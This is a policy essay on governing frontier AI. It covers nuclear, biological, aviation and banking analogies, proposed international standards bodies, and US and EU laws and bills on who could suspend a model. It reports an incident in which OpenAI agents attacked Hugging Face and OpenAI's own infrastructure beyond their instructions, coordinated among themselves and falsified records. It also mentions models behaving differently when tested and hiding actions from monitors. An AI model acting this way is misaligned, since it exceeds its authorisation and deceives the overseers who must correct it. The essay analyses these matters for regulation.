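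Private ownership also distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can decide to release a model that may contribute to harm to millions, but the harm would come later, when other people misuse the model. Governments have never released a nuclear weapon to the public. A 2026 Foreign Affairs article on the nuclear analogy adds that companies have strong commercial motives and develop AI faster than states can regulate it.

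Secrecy is a harder problem for AI inspections than private ownership. Inspectors already work in private industry. The IAEA visits reactors that companies run, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants. A company also has to obey its own government, while a state can turn inspectors away, as Iran has done. But concern over American drug companies' trade secrets helped to defeat a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and AI developers have even more to protect. Chatham House, a London research institute, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes, and that the US government prefers to shield its industry from any regulation.

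The difference that most weakens the case for nuclear-style control is how easily AI can be copied. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an early statement of the case, said that AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. The AI Frontiers article casts doubt on whether controlling chips would solve this, citing large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and predicting that Chinese firms will catch up in making their own. It also raises the question of what a cap on the best models would achieve if free models slightly behind them were good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

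A model can't be copied until someone has trained it, so a limit on training takes effect before there is a file to steal. But this protection is temporary. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models running on consumer hardware. Export controls also provide only a delay, according to the AI Frontiers article, and the policy question is how to use it. A few years could help a great deal if governments used them to strengthen their defences rather than assuming the delay was permanent.

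Finally, AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis argue that a well-founded fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA and the NPT. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that talk of such a risk distracted people from documented harms to ethnic minorities and people in poor countries.

There is now good evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions and hide it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity test, but nobody had told them to attack that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. About 1,200 AI agents took part, according to Trager (2026), a political scientist at Oxford writing in Foreign Affairs.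 They set up a message board to plan the attack and falsified records of what they had done. The incident was a long way from causing mass death. The Foreign Affairs article on the nuclear analogy argues that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure, because they have caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

A disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong rules, though governments may in practice wait for one before they regulate machine learning strictly. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed, and the NPT took more than two decades. Governments banned biological weapons without a comparable catastrophe, and the scientists at Asilomar acted before anyone had been hurt. If the danger is extinction, waiting for a disaster to prove it would mean acting too late to prevent it.

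### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The fullest case against restricting AI models is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, technologies that can transform society but do so over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument by distinguishing between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly too, however fast laboratories develop it, with the longest delays in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

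Proponents of norms and standards distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A system may be very good at planning, but it needs money, access and authority to do much, and people decide whether to grant them. An AI that interpreted its instructions in disastrous ways would probably fail at small tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. Proponents consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative, and think that ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep people in control.

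On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password, can look just like honest marketing. The difference is the sender's purpose, which the model may not have information about. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and web browsers.

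Advocates of norms and standards object to non-proliferation because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep models scarce. They also see danger if the controls succeed. If a few companies supplied all the strong models, thousands of products would share the same flaws, and an attacker who found one could exploit it in all of them. A society that had relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands would also have little protection once a model leaked.

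Resilience means assuming that dangerous capabilities will spread, and making the resulting harm harder to cause, quicker to notice and easier to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better cybersecurity and pandemic defences, more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. For example, attackers can use automated tools to find software flaws, but developers can run the same tools first and fix what they find. Many of these policies would be useful even if the essay's forecast proved wrong, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a major advantage over bans.

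Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified and qualified their thesis that AI is a normal technology. In September 2025 they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement on the common ground between their thesis and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that if developers soon built and deployed an AI that could do essentially everything people can do, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that this would happen so soon.

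That concession makes much of the dispute one about timing, and recent official evidence challenges the case for norms. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was highly uncertain, but if it is right, society may not have decades to adapt. OpenAI also says cyber defenders' current advantage may be temporary.

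In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn argues against learning from each harm as it appears. Programmers can repair a bad update, but institutions are much easier to break than to rebuild, so people who want to transform society should bear the burden of proof. This criticism applies better to a policy of waiting for harm than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want defences in place beforehand. Still, it points to the weakness of resilience, which works best when harms are limited and people get another chance. Better backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, and vaccines and clean indoor air would reduce the damage from an engineered pandemic, but it is much less clear what would help people recover from a permanent loss of control over AI.

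### Biology as the closer model

In some ways AI resembles biology more than nuclear technology. In both fields, the knowledge is published in journals and held by many thousands of people, and the dangerous material is easy to copy. Biological governance also combines measures that would suit AI: an international ban without inspectors, licences for the most dangerous laboratories, and checks by DNA suppliers.

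Norms and standards have had some success in biology. Several great powers once openly kept germ weapons, and today no government admits to having any or claims a right to them. Genetic engineering grew into a large industry under the risk-based rules that followed Asilomar. A similar approach to AI might ban a few uses outright and require stronger precautions as models become more capable. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would extend a prohibition that nearly every state already accepts.

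Biological weapons control fails as a model for stopping a determined government. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. National rules have also been weak. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) called governments ineffectual at regulating synthetic biology.

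The commercial incentives also differ. Few companies earn much from anthrax or Ebola, so a government can license the laboratories that hold them at little cost to the economy. AI developers, however, usually most want to sell their most capable model. The biologists who paused their experiments in the 1970s lost some research time, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a rival.

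Once a model has spread, biology is the better comparison. But training still needs thousands of specialised chips, so AI is easier to police than biology at that stage, and the nuclear comparison is more useful than its critics allow.

### How aviation and banking standards work

Afina and Lewis would borrow staged releases, audits and risk assessments from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and would draw on the UN's climate panel. The AI Frontiers article also names the FDA as a model, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization. These models vary widely in strictness. The FDA uses licensing, which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. This is much stricter than most existing AI law.

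The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 convention, has 193 member states. Its council adopts detailed standards in areas such as pilot training and aircraft maintenance. Each government puts the standards into national law, or tells ICAO where its own rules differ, and then supervises its own airlines. ICAO audits the governments and publishes serious failings. It cannot fine airlines or ground planes, but other countries can refuse to let a plane land.

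Failing to meet international aviation standards can limit where a country's airlines fly. In 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers after an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) exposed serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Thailand overhauled its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed its warning in 2017.

The aviation industry also routinely learns from failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* credits American leadership in aviation partly to independent public investigations of crashes and to a system that legally protects people who report near misses. AI developers could copy both. However, AI failures can be easier to hide than crashes, because an AI system may damage a company's network without outsiders hearing of it.

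The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, relies more on economic pressure. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies, and has no treaty. According to Trager, its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators work, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list.

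Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) must apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving countries on its blacklist. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose access to dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. Grey-listed countries pay more for finance. The FATF can also act quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

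Trager considers the FATF particularly effective at changing how states behave. It has changed their laws but has had less effect on crime. A 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. The task force has also been more cautious with powerful countries. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it.

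### Trager's standards body

Trager and others proposed certifying whole countries for AI safety in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The 2026 article turns the idea into a plan that Trager thinks governments could carry out within months:

1. A group of countries founds the organisation through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, without a treaty.
2. The members agree on safety standards. They might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety tests. AI could develop its own successors only under strict supervision, and people would have to be able to stop the process.
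3. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its companies.
4. The organisation assesses the governments. Laws are public, so its staff could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without sending an inspector to California. It certifies countries that meet the standards and lists those that do not.
5. Members make trade depend on the result. They can refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

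The trade penalties could be severe. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, Germany the optics, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan essential materials. Countries that complied would get better access to models and computing power.

According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, cloud companies would have a role like that of banks under the FATF. They would analyse activity on the chips they rent out and report violations. Every member would impose the same duty, so a company that complied would not have to fear losing customers to a laxer rival in another member state. A global register of computing power could follow.

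Common standards would fill a gap. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Common standards would also require less trust than a halt. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a halt if it could not confirm that Beijing was observing it. With common standards, either government could check the other's published laws.

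A law may still do very little in practice. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, write that certification schemes commonly fail in two ways: the certificate does not reflect real practice, or the scheme does not achieve its aim. Trager's organisation would be vulnerable to the first failure because it starts by reading laws. Reports from cloud companies would help, but the largest developers run many of their own chips, so they would in effect be reporting on themselves.

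Military AI is another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, where the rules are often unpublished. A country could therefore regulate its companies well while its defence ministry runs a secret AI project. Trager accepts that secret state programmes could not be stopped without chip tracking and on-site inspections, and sees the organisation as preparation for stronger measures.

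The United States and China, the two leading powers, are also the hardest to pressure. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Trager proposes giving the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though neither would be exempt from the standards. Either country could then block a rule it disliked, much as it could under MIRI's draft.

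If they refused to join, Trager would start without them. Their companies might still follow the standards to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. This is plausible for modest requirements such as outside testing. The Netherlands and South Korea seem less likely to cut off supplies to American companies, since both depend on the United States for their defence. The FATF's early members could put pressure on everyone else because they included the countries that controlled the main financial centres, whereas a coalition without the United States would have to put pressure on the country with most of the chips.

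### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Hopes for a single global AI regulator rose in 2023 but soon faded. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), by early 2024 many experts expected a set of overlapping institutions instead, because the problems and the parties involved were too varied for one body.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can tell developers what to do. The panel summarises evidence for governments without prescribing policy, much like the climate panel that Afina and Lewis recommended. The Dialogue gives every member state a place to discuss AI, and the Assembly scheduled the first session for July 2026 in Geneva. The think tank Brookings titled its guide to that season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

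The "IAEA for AI" that Norway and Finland proposed in September 2026 would go further than either body. Countries with few AI companies have good reasons to want the UN involved. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), published in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, argues that most African countries use frontier models without making any, and may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It also argues that the distrust between Washington and Beijing is a reason to have internationally verified standards.

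Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want to give middle powers more leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal that India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others admit AI products to their combined markets only if developers test models before release and accept independent audits. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed an international AI agency by October. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a safety agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

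Britain hopes to use the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes both the United States and China. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham set out the principles of a "Manchester Compact", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists as four guardrails:

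- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims, and nobody has yet said what would count as breaking them. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. If the G20 adopted standards that a government could clearly meet or fail, the compact could become the founding declaration that Trager has in mind. The group's record suggests a weaker outcome, since the AI principles it adopted in 2019 are non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI,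 and takes this as evidence of real cooperation. But governments can easily agree to friendly wording that commits them to nothing.

The American government opposes even the weaker plans. Before the Miami summit, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The US counterpart of Britain's institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration calls all AI "super intelligence". It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. But Trager notes that in November Trump spoke of agreeing with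 Xi Jinping to introduce joint safeguards.

Burnham's precedent is Gordon Brown, who used the last British presidency of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash had already cost every member money. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, reported that few people knew what form the compact would take. Britain was expected to avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead, aiming for a deal at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

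## The case for regulating AI developers by national law

A country can pass a law regulating AI developers without a treaty or China's agreement. Most frontier developers are American, so Congress could bind nearly all of them at once. The European Union and three American states have already passed laws regulating these companies. Many supporters of national law also want international rules, but a legislature can act while diplomats are still negotiating.

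Supporters of regulation also doubt that developers can supervise themselves. A voluntary commitment reflects the company's own view of how much risk is acceptable. That "is not how this works in any other industry", Representative Greg Casar told reporters (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, says that stronger models are harder to oversee, and that it is harder to understand why they act as they do (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

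### Whom to regulate, and when

A law can attach duties to a use, a model or a developer. Rules about uses are the most familiar. For example, a regulator can require a hospital to check a diagnostic system, whoever made it. Much of the EU AI Act works this way, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them itself and no customer was involved, so a rule about customers' uses would not have applied.

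Rules about models apply once training compute passes a threshold, whoever the developer is. Rules about developers apply to companies above a certain size. They can cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as the security of their buildings and protection for whistleblowers, but they miss small companies with dangerous models. Recent American laws and bills mostly combine the two. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defends this combination as a way to reach the handful of companies that matter and leave start-ups alone.

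Lawmakers also have to choose how much to demand. A disclosure law makes a developer publish a safety plan and report incidents, but lets it proceed. An audit law adds an outside auditor, who may check whether the plan is good or only whether the company followed it, in which case a company with a bad plan can still pass. Licensing forbids the activity until an authority permits it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 comes close to licensing. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

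Product law usually starts to apply when a company sells a product. That timing suits the risk of misuse, since most outsiders cannot misuse a model before its release. Loss of control can start earlier, as soon as staff give a model access to a network. A developer may also use a model internally for months to write code and train its successor. A law that starts at release would leave that period to the company's discretion, and might even encourage the company to keep its riskiest model for internal use.

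### What a reactor operator has to show

Nuclear power stations are the usual example of strict licensing. An American company cannot load fuel into a new reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is satisfied with the design, the site, the staff and the emergency plans. Alongside hundreds of engineering rules, the NRC uses numerical benchmarks. The best known is that serious damage to the reactor core should be expected less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a large early release of radiation, the figure is once in 100,000 years.

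The applicant's engineers do the calculation. They list the events that could start an accident and the failures that would have to follow each one. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years. One time in 1,000, both backup generators then fail to start, and one time in 10 after that, operators fail to restore power before the fuel overheats. Multiplying these rates gives one such accident in 300,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of and compare the total with the benchmark.

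This method has led its users to underestimate risk. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, or that the calculation accounts for any connection between them. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark, though most of those reactor-years belong to older designs. Still, engineers can debate a reactor calculation line by line, because pumps and valves have failure records going back decades and physicists understand how fuel melts.

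Nobody can calculate the probability of an accident for a frontier model as engineers can for a nuclear reactor. There is no agreed list of ways in which an accident could start, and no record of how often each safeguard fails. Failures are unlikely to be independent, since every copy of a model has the same flaws and a developer may use one model to monitor another. The design changes every few months. AI has no equivalent of radiation dose, which engineers can relate to deaths. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

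Developers can test whether a model helps a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, or how often it finds a way into a protected network. These tests show what a model can do under certain conditions, but anyone using them to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe also has to guess how many people would try to cause one, how many would succeed and what would stop them.

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has this gap. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill sets no number for either. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use this test to justify a very large risk.

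Supporters of licensing disagree about what to do without the numbers. Requiring proof to the standard of a reactor licence would amount to a ban for now. Some would welcome that, because they think a company should not make a product it cannot show is unlikely to kill everyone. Others would accept a written safety case, in which the company sets out its argument and evidence for outsiders to challenge. That is more practical, but the decision then depends on the judgement of officials or auditors, and competent ones may disagree.

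### What a pathogen laboratory has to show

Laboratories that hold dangerous germs face a simpler test. If a laboratory holds a germ on the government's list, it must register, let the FBI vet its staff and admit inspectors. Whether the rules apply is therefore usually a matter of fact, and the laboratory does not have to calculate the chance of a pandemic.

Lawmakers could copy much of this for AI without waiting for better measurements. Officials could register developers, vet people who can copy a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and inspect how the weights are secured. The FRONTIER Act includes a light form of registration. A large developer would have to give the Commerce Department its owners' names and a contact before building or running a frontier model, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

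Registration lets the government know who holds dangerous material, but it does not ensure that they handle it carefully. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its registered laboratory at Dugway in Utah had, for about a decade, been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it. Nobody died, but inspectors had missed the mistake for years.

### Paying for accidents

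Under liability law, a company decides how careful to be and pays damages if people get hurt. The regulator does not need to know how risky a model is, because the company has a reason to find out.

Congress changed this arrangement for nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would not cover a large accident and utilities would not build reactors without insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American operator now carries about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays into a pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do.

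The pool would be worth copying for AI because it guarantees money for victims and gives each company a stake in its competitors' safety. The cap is harder to defend, because a company that will never pay in full for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. But removing the cap would have a limited effect, because a company can't pay more than it has. Japanese law put no limit on what the owner of Fukushima had to pay, and the government still had to rescue the company because the damage was many times what it could afford.

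Liability fails for existential risk because nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial fix: courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it caused. Courts would need to estimate that risk, and the numbers for doing so are missing.

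Congress may still write some liability into law. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been drafting a bill that would make developers legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to Politico reporting cited in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. But the FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct. This should attract more firms to auditing, but an auditor who missed a problem would face little penalty beyond losing its licence.

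### An industry that inspects itself

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 injured nobody directly, but it frightened the public about every reactor in the country. Support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, proposes INPO as a model for AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science).

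INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the chief executives of the other utilities, but not with the public. A poor grade embarrasses the plant's chief executive in front of peers and may raise the plant's insurance costs. Inspectors who run reactors themselves also notice things that a government official might miss.

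Bhardwaj suggests that AI developers could test one another's models before release, share safety information and agree on forbidden capabilities. Elon Musk has similarly suggested peer review before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Bhardwaj grants that such a body could become a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and says it would work only with public authority behind it.

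In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so one could help another run a safer plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and helping one another in this way would mean showing their newest models to rivals. The utilities' safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. An equivalent body for AI would probably need a law to give it similar backing and some protection from competition law.

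### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", although the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to withdraw a model and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply mainly to models that a company offers in the EU, so they largely exclude purely internal use.

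California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, report on each new model and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to report a safety incident, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The plan Anthropic published to comply covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

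New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

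California has since moved towards audits too. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 has a state agency designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither gives the state a way to switch a model off. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to do so.

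| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents in 15 days | Since January 2026 |
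| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety plan, report incidents in 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Safety teams, outside auditors | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

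Congress has passed no comparable law. The closest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). AP describes it as voluntary and concerned largely with internal and external auditors, and President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire their auditors. A company that misses the deadline breaks no law. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the auditors will start work before they know what to check against.

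### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards were not enough to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

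Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, calls the directive a blunt trade instrument that officials had to improvise with. It had no risk threshold and gave officials no options between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

That same month an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the release of one model at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licence in practice. The public cannot tell what test the government applies. LaCasse reports that the White House shared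 the outlines with a few companies, and that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the rest.

The US government has already used the power to stop a model, without a published standard. This weakens the common objection that a licensing law would give it a new and dangerous power. A law could at least specify who may use that power, on what evidence and for how long.

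### Who could stop a model, and on what proof

Four proposals answer those questions differently.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

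The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts, without warning in a real emergency. The order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the department would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Courts could not intervene until the order was final, except on constitutional claims. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring ten years in prison. Orders could cover models used only inside the company.

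Licensed auditors would help the Secretary find the danger. Each of the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending across three years, would have to hire one. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, report at least every six months, and alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but only after an incident. Qualifying incidents would include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown, even if little harm resulted, as well as a model causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for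 reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would shift the burden of proof to developers. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public release, much as a nuclear reactor operator must. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for violators and dissolution for companies. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This definition is much broader than the usual one, and today's best models may already come close to meeting it. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people, which models have already shown.

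Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, gives a judge the final decision on suspending a model. The Commerce Department would have to apply to the federal district court in Washington and show a foreseeable and imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* gives the harm thresholds as 50 people or $1 billion, the same as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could halt a model by itself. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, adds that the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

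| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary view that catastrophe is imminent, then written findings |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new AI department, after an initial pause by law | None from the government; the developer needs approval |
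| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |

The Hugging Face break-in, which did far less than $1 billion in damage, is a useful test of these proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours as a loss of control, and the Secretary could have suspended the models on the grounds that the next break-in might be far worse. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have had to accept that argument before the models could be suspended. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, while this breach began in a test of an unreleased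 model.

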